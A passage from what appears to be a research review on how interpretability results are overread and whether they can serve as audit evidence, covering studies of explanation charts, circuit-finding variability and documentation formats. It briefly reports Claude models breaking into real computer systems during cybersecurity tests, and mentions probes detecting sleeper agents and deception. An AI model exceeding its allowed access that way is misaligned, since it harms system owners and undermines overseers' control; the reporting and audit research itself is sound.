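Cammarata thinks the earlier belief in superposition also spread further than its evidence justified. In 2020, Cammarata, Chris Olah and colleagues presented a circuit in which an image model appeared to store information about cars in neurons for dogs. Cammarata now reports never having seen another such circuit and knowing of no other published example. Researchers did have other reasons to doubt that single neurons were understandable. Shone and Dunlap cite several later studies in which neurons responded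 to many unrelated inputs.

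## Why are results overread even when the warning is in view?

A reader can see a caveat and still draw the conclusion it rules out. Researchers have tested several possible causes, including charts that are too easy to read, impressive technical detail and readers' own expectations. In most of these experiments, participants had a tutorial or some background facts but no explicit warning, so the evidence is indirect. Incentives probably matter too, but there is even less evidence on them.

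### Charts that are too easy to read

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a dataset, a model trained on it and a tool for explaining the model. The data came from the 1994 US census, and the model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Some used SHAP. Others used a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate effect for each input, so a chart can show each effect as a curve. Everyone received a printed tutorial.

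The researchers had planted faults in the data. For instance, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average for the dataset, so the model's predictions jumped at that age. Only four of the 11 participants noticed, although any sign of confusion counted as noticing. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, but they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant who saw the jump at 38 said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Several trusted the tools because they were public and popular.

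Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the names on the charts so that the least important inputs appeared the most important. These participants were less confident in the model, so they were paying some attention to the charts' content. But they were as confident in the explanations as the other participants, and few people in either group voiced suspicion. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model as ready to use. At most 6% could accurately say what the scores on any of the three kinds of chart represented, even with a tutorial available.

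Everyone in those studies had charts, so the results don't show that the charts caused the mistakes. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) added a control group. They asked 119 practitioners five multiple-choice questions about similar data and a similar model.

| Tool | Average time on the questions | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7 minutes | 59% |
| GAM charts | 3.9 minutes | 44% |
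| SHAP charts | 4.6 minutes | 42% |
| Microsoft's interactive dashboard | 3.3 minutes | 41% |
| Google's interactive tool | 4.6 minutes | 42% |

The 17% loss of accuracy reported in the abstract is in percentage points, so accuracy was more than a quarter lower than the control group's 59%. Kaur and colleagues think that people with charts settled for an answer that seemed good enough, since many of their wrong answers were the ones that looked most obvious on the chart. People without a tool wrote more code and read more documentation, which may have made them look harder at the data. The harm may be smaller in ordinary work, because the researchers deliberately included wrong answers that the charts made tempting.

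Readability helps explain why a tidy list of words could hide the rowing clubs in the drought topic, and why doctors accepted wrong diagnoses when the saliency map looked sensible. It explains less about the misreading of METR's graph, since many people read the number correctly but misunderstood what the hours meant.

### Does technical detail make a bad explanation convincing?

In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues asked people to rate good and bad explanations of psychological findings. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking someone else's point of view, while the bad one restated the finding. Some participants also read that brain scans pointed to circuits in the frontal lobe, a detail that added nothing to either explanation. *Replicating the 'seductive allure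 of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reports that this addition raised the ratings of bad explanations among 81 novices and 22 neuroscience students, but not among 48 experts.

A finding from another 2008 experiment, that a picture of a brain makes an article more credible, has not held up well. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, repeated the experiment ten times with nearly 2,000 people. When they combined their data with the original results, the picture raised ratings by only 0.07 points on a four-point scale. Farah and Hook (2013), in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, also found little support for the claim. They point out that a brain image can contain relevant information, in which case people ought to find the article more persuasive.

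The evidence for an effect is better when the irrelevant neuroscience is in words. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments that found a mild effect on laypeople, about a quarter of a standard deviation. The effect was stronger for text than for images, and stronger on how satisfied people felt than on how convinced they were or which verdict they chose as mock jurors. In an online experiment with 430 people, Väth and colleagues found that irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among those with less expertise. But when they tried one of Weisberg's explanations on 887 students, the neuroscience hardly changed the bad version's rating and lowered the good version's from 0.83 to 0.28 on a scale from −2 to 2.

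Cruz and Lombrozo, in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (2025), ran nine experiments to find out why useless detail can make an explanation more satisfying. Some of the explanations were circular, such as that crushed candy can give off light because someone has crushed it. Adding jargon to these, such as a mention of colliding "charged leptons", raised average satisfaction from about 2.8 to 3.5, although people did not find them any easier to understand. Participants seemed to assume that the jargon filled the gap in the reasoning. Invented words such as "dryholysis" also raised satisfaction, but jargon did not when the explanation was already complete. Satisfaction with the jargon version fell by 0.42 points after participants had tried to write an explanation themselves.

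Terms such as "layer 20" and "activations" could have the same effect on an official who reads that a chatbot protects children because a child-safety feature activates. But these experiments did not use findings about AI, and none of the cases in the earlier sections clearly depends on jargon. The effect is also small, so technical detail is probably a minor cause of overreading, and mostly among people outside the field.

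### Seeing what one expects

In *Objectifying the Subjective*, Hingmire, Li and colleagues (2025) studied how people label topics. Each of 36 participants labelled five topics from one of three collections: research papers on language processing, speeches in the US Senate, and programmers' questions about software design. For each topic, they saw the 25 most probable words, chose a label and explained their choice.

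People tended to start from a few words that meant something to them and interpret the rest to fit. A list that included "lock", "thread" and "transaction" reminded one participant of a university course on operating systems and another of databases. Word order mattered to some people too. One called a topic "Logical entailment" because those were its first two words, and admitted that a different term at the top might have changed the label.

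The researchers had told participants that the Senate speeches dated from 2015 to 2017, but some ignored this. The study took place in spring 2024, and one participant labelled a list containing "russia", "ukraine" and "allies" as "Ukraine and Russian Conflict", citing the current war. Another chose "Assistance" because of American help to Ukraine since the war began. A label about Ukraine was plausible, since Russia had annexed Crimea in 2014, but both participants based their labels on events that happened after the speeches.

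Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a case of overreading with a warning in view. It does not show how common the mistake is, or whether the dates helped anyone, because it had no comparison group that did not know them. Hingmire alone sorted the participants' explanations into themes.

Expectations also help to explain why Thomas Manzini and colleagues took "police" as support for their hypothesis after accidentally reversing their own analogy.

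### What a name adds

People like names even when the names explain nothing. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites an experiment by Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo in which people preferred explanations that included an empty label for the thing being explained. Tool builders need short names for what they measure, and often borrow everyday words that mean more than the mathematics supports.

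"Attention" is an example. In a transformer, each attention head calculates how much the numbers at one position in a text should draw on the numbers at every other position. The weight that position i gives to position j is

a<sub>ij</sub> = exp(q<sub>i</sub> · k<sub>j</sub> / √d) / Σ<sub>m</sub> exp(q<sub>i</sub> · k<sub>m</sub> / √d),

where q<sub>i</sub> and k<sub>j</sub> are lists of d numbers calculated from the two positions. The weights for each position add up to one. The head then multiplies each weight by another list of numbers, v<sub>j</sub>, and adds up the results. Suppose one word has a weight of 0.8 and a value of 0.1, and another has a weight of 0.2 and a value of 2. The first contributes 0.08 and the second 0.4, so the word with more "attention" has much less influence on the result.

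Researchers may nevertheless see a high weight between "Labradoodle" and "dog" and conclude that the head has recognised a Labradoodle as a kind of dog. This reading assumes that the numbers at a word's position still represent that word in later layers. Abdelhalim and colleagues tested that assumption and found that, by the middle layers, the numbers were much less similar to the word's original embedding, because each layer mixes in information from other positions. When they shuffled the embeddings or added noise to the attention scores, the attention maps still seemed to show linguistic structure, much as an edge detector's outlines had resembled saliency maps.

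Researchers sometimes say that a model "knows" the properties of things if a program can predict those properties from the model's embeddings. Abdelhalim and colleagues questioned this use of the word. When they replaced ratings of words' meanings with numbers based on the words' lengths, the program still got high scores, so such scores do not show that the model knows what words mean.

With topic models, the analyst adds a second name by labelling each topic. Hingmire and colleagues describe a 2008 study in which David Hall and colleagues named one topic "Classical MT" (machine translation) and another "Statistical MT", then used them to argue that the field had gone through a paradigm shift. The word list for "Classical MT" began "japanese, method, case, sentence, analysis", and the researchers did not explain how they had chosen the label. The field had turned to statistical methods,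 so the conclusion was sound, but a reader who did not already know this could not check whether the topic measured the older approach.

### Choices hidden in the software

A default, which is a setting that a program uses unless the user changes it, is easy to overlook because the output rarely mentions it. The rule that stopped word2vec software from returning "computer programmer" is the clearest example so far, but topic models have defaults too. MALLET's default setting treats all topics as about equally common, unless the user turns on an option that lets some become more prominent than others. Someone who has never read the manual may not know that this option exists.

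Researchers often disclose such settings in a few words. Hingmire and colleagues write that they used MALLET "with default values of hyperparameters". This is enough to repeat the analysis with the same software, but other readers can't learn from it what the program assumed. The omission probably made little difference in that study, which was about how people read topics, but it would matter more in a study that used the topics to measure a trend.

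Display settings can also mislead people. In the 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, charts from the same tool had different scales. One participant called this a "cardinal sin", but many others did not notice and misjudged how much each input had contributed to a prediction. A reader can therefore have the documentation and still not know that there is anything to look up. These are individual cases, so they do not show how often a default changes someone's conclusion.

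### Are users more certain than makers?

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie proposed what became known as the certainty trough. The trough is the low point on a graph of how much different groups doubt a technology, and it represents people who use or manage the technology without making it. The makers have considerable doubts, because they know how many judgement calls went into it. Doubt is highest among outsiders who distrust the institution behind the technology or support a rival one.

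Myanna Lahsen examined this idea in *Seductive Simulations?* (2005) by observing and interviewing climate modellers and the scientists around them. Her findings did not fully match it. Makers and users were often hard to tell apart, and modellers were sometimes worse than users at seeing their own models' shortcomings.

The nearest evidence on interpretability tools addresses a different question, how more experienced users compare with less experienced ones. In the 2020 survey by Kaur and colleagues, people with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less inclined to deploy the model. They were also less confident that the explanations were reasonable. The paper calls this link between experience and confidence strong, but the correlation was only −0.17.

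In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use SHAP. Novices let the charts guide their exploration, while experts began with their own hypotheses and used the charts selectively. The experts were more cautious, but they answered 74% of the test questions correctly, compared with 81% for the novices. With so few people, that gap could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the novices did well because they studied every chart, whereas the experts skimmed. So more cautious users do not necessarily read a result more accurately.

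METR's graph fits the certainty trough fairly well, since Thomas Kwa, who helped make it, expressed more doubts than many of the people who cited it. The "homemaker" analogy doesn't fit, because James Zou, who helped produce it, repeated it without mentioning the exclusion rule, and it was outsiders who tested the rule's effect.

### Who gains from a stronger claim?

Researchers want people to read their papers, and "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying" is a more attractive title than one about classifying true and false statements. Journals may prefer a clear discovery to a result with many conditions. A company that sells a monitoring tool gains if customers believe the tool detects deception rather than a pattern that sometimes accompanies it. An official who must show that a developer has met a requirement needs a finding to put in the file, and "present" is more useful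 there than "decodable at layer 20, in English".

These motives are plausible, but it is hard to show that they caused any particular overstatement. Exaggeration may not even bring much benefit. British universities got little extra coverage from inflated press releases, although their press officers may have expected more.

There is better evidence that people are less critical of results they agree with. *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* (Scurich and Shniderman, 2014) reports two experiments in which people read a newspaper article about a neuroscience study. Participants judged the study sound when its outcome matched their existing beliefs, but criticised the identical study when it did not. An official who hopes that a system is safe may treat a probe result the same way. The official would also be motivated by a deadline or a budget, which the experiments did not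 test.

### Are the builders mostly to blame?

Some critics would put most of the blame on builders. If a paper's introduction makes a claim that its limitations section withdraws, a reader who repeats the introduction has reported the paper accurately. The "homemaker" analogy, whose exclusion rule is in an appendix, and Gurnee and Tegmark's "world models" caption are similar cases. Both had caveats available, but the stronger claim was easier to find and remember.

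The wider evidence from interpretability and health research also suggests that builders contribute to overreading, because their own papers often contain the overstatement. Their wording is therefore probably the largest single cause.

But exaggerated wording cannot be the only cause. Hingmire and colleagues made no exaggerated claim about the Senate speeches, and some participants still ignored the dates. The data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' 2020 study had tutorials that explained the scores, and most could not say what the scores meant. More careful wording would not have prevented these mistakes. Even METR's prominent corrections have not stopped people misreading its graph, although its original announcement may have contributed to the problem.

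Several causes can contribute to the same mistake, but each fits some of the earlier cases better than others.

| Cause | Case it helps to explain | Case it does not explain well |
|---|---|---|
| Readable output | The "drought" label on a topic that also covers rowing | METR's hours read as time an AI can work alone |
| Expectations | "Police" accepted as the answer to a reversed analogy | "Homemaker" in place of "computer programmer" |
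| Names | METR's "time horizon" | Guided backpropagation maps that ignored the model |
| Software defaults | "Homemaker" in place of "computer programmer" | A probe for true statements described as detecting lies |
| Distance from production | The incident database's entry on word embeddings | Zou's retelling of the "homemaker" result |
| Incentives | Titles that promise a lie detector | Inflated press releases that gained little coverage |
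| Builders' wording | "World models" in a figure caption | LDA's topics taken literally despite the footnote |

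## Can interpretability results serve as audit evidence?

An audit finding is worth more if a second auditor would reach it too. Two studies give reasons to doubt that white-box evidence, which comes from a model's internals, meets that standard yet. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied an analyst's settings within published practice, and the conclusion about one small model usually changed. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a language model write audit reports, and the model readily cited internal evidence from the wrong case.

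### Who wants this evidence?

The most detailed legal requirements are in the European Union's AI Act. Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, must write technical documentation for the authorities. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what this documentation must contain, including "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". Providers must also assess which technical measures would help deployers, the organisations that use the system, interpret its outputs.

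Annex IV lists a system's "general logic" among the design specifications, alongside the main design choices and what the system is meant to optimise. It does not name any interpretability method. A provider might therefore meet the "general logic" requirement by explaining how its engineers designed the system, without examining any activations.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left the wording of Annex IV unchanged. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postpones the documentation duty to 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply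 by August 2030.

Article 86 of the Act gives individuals a right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer uses the output of a high-risk system to make a decision with legal or similarly serious effects, and the person believes the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, they can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the consumer organisation BEUC, calls for explanations that are good enough for people to challenge decisions. Even an accurate list of attention heads would do little to help a rejected loan applicant challenge the decision.

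The amendment did not postpone Article 86, and the Act's general starting date is still August 2026, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms. But the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so the right in Article 86 may be hard to use before then.

Regulators may also ask for more than documents. Under the amended Act, the EU's AI Office can order the companies it supervises to give access to their AI systems and explain them, and it can appoint outside auditors. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers from 2028. It is the first US state to do so, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

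Developers have their own reasons to look inside a model after something goes wrong. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and found no attempt at concealment. Investigators can struggle to establish from outputs alone what a model registered or tried to hide, so internal evidence could be valuable in such cases if they can rely on it.

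### How researchers find a circuit

Mahale studied circuits in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The model has 144 attention heads and 12 other processing blocks, and Mahale counted 32,491 connections along which information can flow. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary".

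To find the circuit for this task, a program compares the sentence with an altered version, such as one with different names. For each connection, it estimates how much the model's answer would change if that connection carried its signal from the altered sentence instead of the original. Suppose the model normally scores "Mary" 3 points above "John". If switching one connection cuts the lead to 1 point and switching another cuts it to 2.9, the first matters far more. The program keeps the most influential connections as the circuit.

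The analyst has to make several choices along the way, such as how to alter the sentence, what signal to substitute and how to measure success. Mahale took every option from published software. There were six ways of scoring connections, 22 combinations of substitute signal and altered sentence, four measures of success, three thresholds for choosing the circuit's size, two prompt wordings and five samples of prompts. Together they make

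6 × 22 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 15,840 combinations.

The plan included a seventh way of scoring connections, but that part of the software crashed on its own standard task. Mahale reported the failure but did not repair it.

### The same model, with contradictory findings

Mahale wrote code to turn each circuit into a short claim of the kind a provider might file under Annex IV. Each claim gave the circuit's main location (early, middle or late layers) and size (sparse, moderate or distributed). Mahale published the analysis plan before the main run to avoid choosing rules that favoured a particular result.

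Of the 15,840 combinations, 8,279 produced no circuit that met the threshold, and the other 7,561 each produced a claim. The most common claim was "early layers, distributed", at 41.1% of the 7,561, while "late layers, sparse" made up 28.5%. A regulator who received one of each would have two contradictory accounts of the same model doing the same task.

Mahale's flip rate, F, is the chance that two different combinations picked at random give different claims. If N combinations gave a claim, and n<sub>c</sub> of them gave claim c, then

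F = 1 − Σ<sub>c</sub> n<sub>c</sub>(n<sub>c</sub> − 1) / (N(N − 1)).

Suppose ten analysts use different settings, and six conclude "early", three "late" and one "middle". The sum is 6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 36, and N(N − 1) is 90, so F = 1 − 36/90 = 0.6. Two of these analysts chosen at random would disagree 60% of the time.

Mahale also proposes a rule for deciding whether a claim is "filable", meaning stable enough to submit to a regulator. If π* is the share of combinations that gave the commonest claim, and α is the share of disagreement that the regulator will tolerate, the claim is filable when

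π* ≥ 1 − α.

In the example, π* is 0.6, so the claim fails even if the regulator tolerates 20% disagreement, since π* would have to be at least 0.8. If nine of the ten analysts had agreed, π* would be 0.9, and the claim would pass at a tolerance of 10% but not 5%.

For GPT-2 small, the flip rate was 73.2%. The most common claim had a 41.1% share, about half of what was needed to meet Mahale's most lenient tolerance. Mahale then calculated how far the flip rate would fall if every analyst had to make some of the same choices.

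| What every analyst must keep the same | Pairs of claims that differ |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| Substitute signal | 70.1% |
| Measure of success | 59.4% |
| Circuit size | 27.5% |
| Circuit size, with size also left out of the claim | 27.1% |

A standards body could easily standardize the wrong setting. The choices of substitute signal and altered sentence together explained most of the variation in circuit size, but the measure of success had the largest effect on the claims. Even if only one measure were allowed, most pairs would still disagree.

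### How bad is the disagreement?

The 73.2% figure probably overstates how often competent analysts would disagree. About a third of the claims came from circuits with only ten connections, and the smallest circuits gave the right answer about 51% of the time. If the test was a choice between two names, that is little better than guessing, and a careful analyst would not present such a circuit as an explanation. The figure also weights every combination of settings equally, although analysts tend to use the most popular ones.

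Circuit size accounts for much of the contradiction between the two most common claims. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections gave the claim "early layers, distributed", and they make up about 87% of the circuits that gave it. An analyst who keeps ten connections is describing something very different from one who keeps 10,000, which is nearly a third of the network.

The 27.1% figure is therefore a fairer guide to what would happen under a sensible standard, but it is still high for an audit. More than a quarter of analyst pairs would disagree about which part of the network was mainly responsible, even if their circuits were the same size.

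The circuits carried some meaning, since they were more consistent than random sets of connections of the same size. Mahale found that the real circuits led to different claims in 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for the random sets. Without the adjustment for size, the random sets appeared more consistent. Mahale attributes this to large random sets, which touch every part of the network and so always lead to the same claim.

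This also shows a weakness in the filability rule, which measures whether claims agree, not whether they are true. Since every circuit with 10,000 connections led to the same claim, a provider who studied only circuits of that size would pass with a perfect score. So would a provider who drew 10,000 connections at random. The rule therefore needs a control test to check that the agreement depends on something the model learned. The provider also decides which settings count as defensible. Mahale asks for a citation for each setting, but that would not stop a provider from leaving out those that gave awkward results.

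Some researchers would argue that different circuits can be different views of one mechanism, which would make the contradiction matter less. Mahale tested this by checking whether pairs of circuits got the same sentences right. They agreed on 60% of the sentences, almost exactly the rate expected by chance given their overall accuracy. Mahale's conclusion that the circuits were not interchangeable is reasonable for circuits of moderate size, but the test provides little evidence about the extremes. Circuits that are nearly guessing will not agree beyond chance, and for circuits that are right 95% of the time, the result shows only that their few mistakes fell on different sentences.

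Mahale's standard may also be stricter than audits require. Mahale defines an audit by whether two auditors reach the same conclusion, and so tests whether a second analyst, starting from scratch, would find the same circuit. But a financial auditor checks a company's accounts instead of drawing up new ones. Similarly, a second analyst could take the provider's circuit, disable it with the same settings and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the provider predicted. This check could confirm that the circuit matters, but it would not justify calling it "the" circuit, because another circuit might also pass.

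Mahale studied one task in one model that is tiny by current standards, and warns that the number could change at a larger scale. A repeat on Pythia-160m, another small model, was planned but had not begun when the study appeared in August. Mahale also slightly overstates what the law requires. According to the abstract, providers must file documentation "describing how the system reaches its decisions", but Annex IV requires only a description of the system's general logic.

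### An AI auditor with internal evidence

Yoo examined what happens after the evidence reaches an auditor. The auditor, a small language model called Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote reports on 60 passages from policy documents, including the EU AI Act and Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms. Each report had to identify the issues in the passage, such as who has which duties, and cite evidence for each finding.

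Yoo kept the passages and instructions the same and changed only the package of evidence. The model wrote 600 reports, one for each combination of 60 passages and ten kinds of package. One package held sentences selected from the passage, with short notes. Others held white-box evidence, which Yoo produced by running the passage through a second small model, Gemma 2 2B, and examining its activations.

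Part of the white-box evidence came from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder approximates a model's activations, h, as a sum of separate features,

h ≈ f<sub>1</sub>d<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub>d<sub>2</sub> + f<sub>3</sub>d<sub>3</sub> + …,

where d<sub>k</sub> is a fixed direction for feature k and f<sub>k</sub> is how strongly that feature is active. There may be many thousands of features, but training pushes most of the strengths to zero for any given word. A person or a language model then labels each feature by reading the texts that activate it most. A feature that responds to "must" and "shall" might get the label "legal obligations", but that label is an interpretation, like the name of a topic in a topic model.

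The white-box package also included results from the logit lens, which shows the words that activations in the middle of a model most favour. It also contained records of how the model's predictions changed when Yoo altered its activations, and short written guesses about what the activations meant.

Every item in these packages had a caveat. Under the instructions, the auditor was supposed to treat the evidence as hypotheses or pointers, use the passage as the main source of truth, avoid drawing causal conclusions from a single tool, and cite an item only if it directly supported a finding.

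To help check the results, five human reviewers wrote model answers from the passages and used them to score 240 reports from four of the ten conditions on a scale from 1 to 5. The grounding score measures how well a report ties its main claims to the passage. The misuse score covers overreading the internal evidence, citing too much of it or relying on irrelevant items, so lower is better.

| Evidence in the package | Correctness | Grounding | Usefulness | Misuse |
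|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts from the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| White-box evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| White-box evidence from another case | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

With white-box evidence instead of extracts, grounding fell in 53 of the 60 cases and improved in none. The average number of citations rose from 3.87 to 10.13 per report, which a reader might mistake for thoroughness.

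The auditor preferred evidence it could read easily. It cited 93% of the available sparse autoencoder items, which have plain-language labels, but only 3% of the items about altered activations. A separate experiment suggests that the labels were overstated. Yoo tested which activations in Gemma affected its answers to simple multiple-choice questions about policy language by replacing them. For questions about whether a rule was binding, replacing activations had a clear effect at only two layers, just before the answer, and the effect disappeared when Yoo reworded the prompt. For questions about who held authority, no layer passed the test.

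### Evidence from the wrong case

The last condition in the table is a control in which the auditor received white-box evidence from a different passage without being told. If the auditor checked whether evidence was relevant, it should have cited much less of this evidence.

It cited almost as much, 9.65 items per report, including 96% of the sparse autoencoder items. One passage was about keeping personal information confidential and letting people file complaints. The report got part of this right but supported it with evidence about transparency from another case.

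Reviewers scored 39 of the 60 reports at 4 or more for correctness even though those reports severely misused evidence. These reports are the most worrying, because someone who checked only whether the conclusions were sensible would probably accept them. Each report had a section for cautionary notes, but only three of the 39 used it to warn that the evidence was weak, and only one named an internal tool.

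This is more direct evidence of overreading despite a visible warning than most of the experiments on people provide. But the reader was a small language model that was already old in 2026. Yoo did not test human auditors or a stronger model, and either might have noticed the mismatch.

The misuse scores also need careful interpretation. A report based only on extracts had no internal evidence to misuse, so its score of 1 was almost guaranteed. The wrong-case reports all scored 5, which is unsurprising because every internal item was irrelevant. The correctness scores are less certain than they look. Two reviewers scored the same 80 reports and gave the same correctness score for only 48% of them. Their scores were within one point of each other for 91%, but one point can decide whether a report counts among the 39.

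The task also put white-box evidence at a disadvantage, because the question was what a policy passage meant, and the best evidence for that was the passage itself. Gemma's activations could show only how Gemma processed the text, which might be directly relevant in an audit of Gemma itself. The study is therefore a good test of whether an AI auditor can ignore distractions, but it doesn't show much about whether white-box evidence helps people audit AI models.

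### Does it help to combine the two?

Reports based on both extracts and white-box evidence scored highest on average for usefulness. They were more useful than reports based on extracts alone in 17 cases, equally useful in 40 and less useful in three. For the passage on confidentiality and complaints, the combined evidence helped the auditor cover both issues fully, whereas the report based on white-box evidence alone concentrated on confidentiality.

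The combined package improved some results, but misuse was higher than with extracts alone in all 60 cases. One passage from the EU AI Act explained when a system is not high-risk, but the report from the combined package called such systems "low risk", which is a different legal category.

It is also unclear why the combination helped. Yoo suggests that the extracts kept the auditor focused on the passage, with the internal evidence as secondary support. But the combined package held about 23 items on average, compared with about three extracts in the smaller one, so the auditor may have benefited from more material. Yoo proposes limiting the combined package to a fixed number of items to separate these explanations. Another useful test would combine the extracts with internal evidence from the wrong case. If the resulting reports scored just as well, the content of the internal evidence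 could not explain the improvement.

### The case for internal access

Neither study is a reason to deny auditors access to a model's internals. Yoo cites Stephen Casper and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that auditors who can only send a model inputs and read its outputs may miss information they need to test a developer's claims. A model might behave well in every test an auditor runs but badly in a situation nobody tested. Probes of model internals detected the sleeper agents without any examples of their bad behaviour.

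Auditors with access to the model's internals can also run their own control tests, which they cannot do if they see only the developer's report. If a developer claims that a feature detects deception, an auditor could check whether the feature also activates on honest fiction and whether disabling it changes the model's answers.

White-box evidence is easier to justify as a lead for auditors to investigate than as grounds for certifying that a system is safe. An auditor who follows a false lead wastes some time, but a false assurance could put a dangerous system into use, and the auditor may never get another chance to discover the mistake. Mahale's results matter most for certification, because a provider could try many defensible settings and file the most reassuring claim.

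### The call for auditable interpretability

Interpretability researchers have begun to ask for common rules. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) begins with two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about how the same kind of neural network does a task. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that their methods were too different for a direct comparison. An official who read only one of the first two papers would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

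Lan and colleagues list common mistakes and a check for each. If researchers tested a method only on hand-picked examples, an auditor should ask for results on random ones. If they tested it only on a trained network, the auditor should ask for a run on a random network. Lan and colleagues also warn that a sparse autoencoder feature may fail to activate on some examples of the concept in its label, so auditors should check how many it misses.

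They propose a public platform where researchers would post failed replications, criticisms and partial results, many of which are now scattered across chat servers and social media. Researchers would use this material to write and revise guidelines for auditors. They also propose software that would record which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on, and alert people who follow a claim when one of these fails.

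Such alerts could help keep warnings from being lost. An alert attached to the "homemaker" analogy might have reached Dwyer and colleagues before they repeated the analogy for the Financial Conduct Authority, but only if someone had entered the criticism and Dwyer's team had looked up the claim. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their platform does not yet have users.

Some researchers think it is too early for standards, or fear that standards would discourage new ideas. Lan and colleagues reply that the guidelines should set only minimum requirements, stay open to revision and never serve as a definitive checklist. That is sensible for research, where different methods can reveal different things, but it may not be enough for regulation. Two of Mahale's analysts could both use random controls and test their circuits by intervening on the model, and still file contradictory claims because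 they measured success differently. Regulators who want comparable filings would have to specify many more of the analyst's choices than Lan and colleagues want to specify for researchers, or accept only claims that hold when those choices change.

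## How should a finding be packaged for policymakers and auditors?

A caveat that would change the reader's decision should appear in the same sentence or table row as the claim, with numbers where possible. Experiments on wording give this advice some support. Less evidence supports the standard forms that researchers have designed for reporting on AI, because few designers have tested whether the forms help readers draw better conclusions.

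### What the existing formats ask for

The most widely used format is the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) recommends that a model card be a page or two long and state what the model is for, what people should not use it for and how it scored in tests.

By July 2024, developers had posted about 450,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) found that only 14% of the cards, about 64,000, mentioned risks. In 96% of those, the text about risks was copied from a set of 2,672 cards. A copied warning may be true, but it is unlikely to describe what is unusual about a particular model.

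Even a good model card helps only people who read it. One person interviewed for *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) wondered "how many people are going to read through all this in advance". *What's documented in AI?* (2024) added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and found that the additions correlated moderately with higher weekly downloads. That might encourage developers to write cards, but downloads do not show whether anyone understood the model's limits.

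*Saliency Cards* (2022) proposes summarizing each saliency method's attributes so that users can compare methods and choose one that suits their task. The researchers discussed example cards with nine people, including a radiologist, in interviews of 30 to 60 minutes. Such interviews can improve a design but cannot show whether a card would stop a doctor from trusting a misleading saliency map.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological capabilities, which someone might misuse. Developers must state the exact model version, the number of runs, the uncertainty and the results under alternative conditions. They must also state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, what would prove their conclusions wrong, and whether anyone disagreed about the interpretation. If a detail is too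 dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement instead.

McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. They stress that STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not of the test, so a developer could get full marks for a clear report of a poor test.

In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 68 papers and designed a short form for reporting a model's test scores, prompting methods, languages, safety tests and outside risk assessments. They filled it in for three models. On the card for Qwen3-4B-Base, every cell under safety evaluations reads "N.A", so an auditor can't tell from the card whether nobody ran a test, nobody published one or none was needed. Dhar and colleagues recommend usability studies with readers but have not yet run any.

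*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a website that gathers published results for 5,816 models. Its default view, for officials and other non-specialists, has three fixed fields for each benchmark: what it measures, its main caveat and who it is for. The site flags missing prompting settings in plain English. Researchers can switch to a more technical view.

In the site's data, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Some developers may have published these settings in places the site does not cover. The team interviewed 12 people, whose feedback was generally positive, and plans a systematic usability study.

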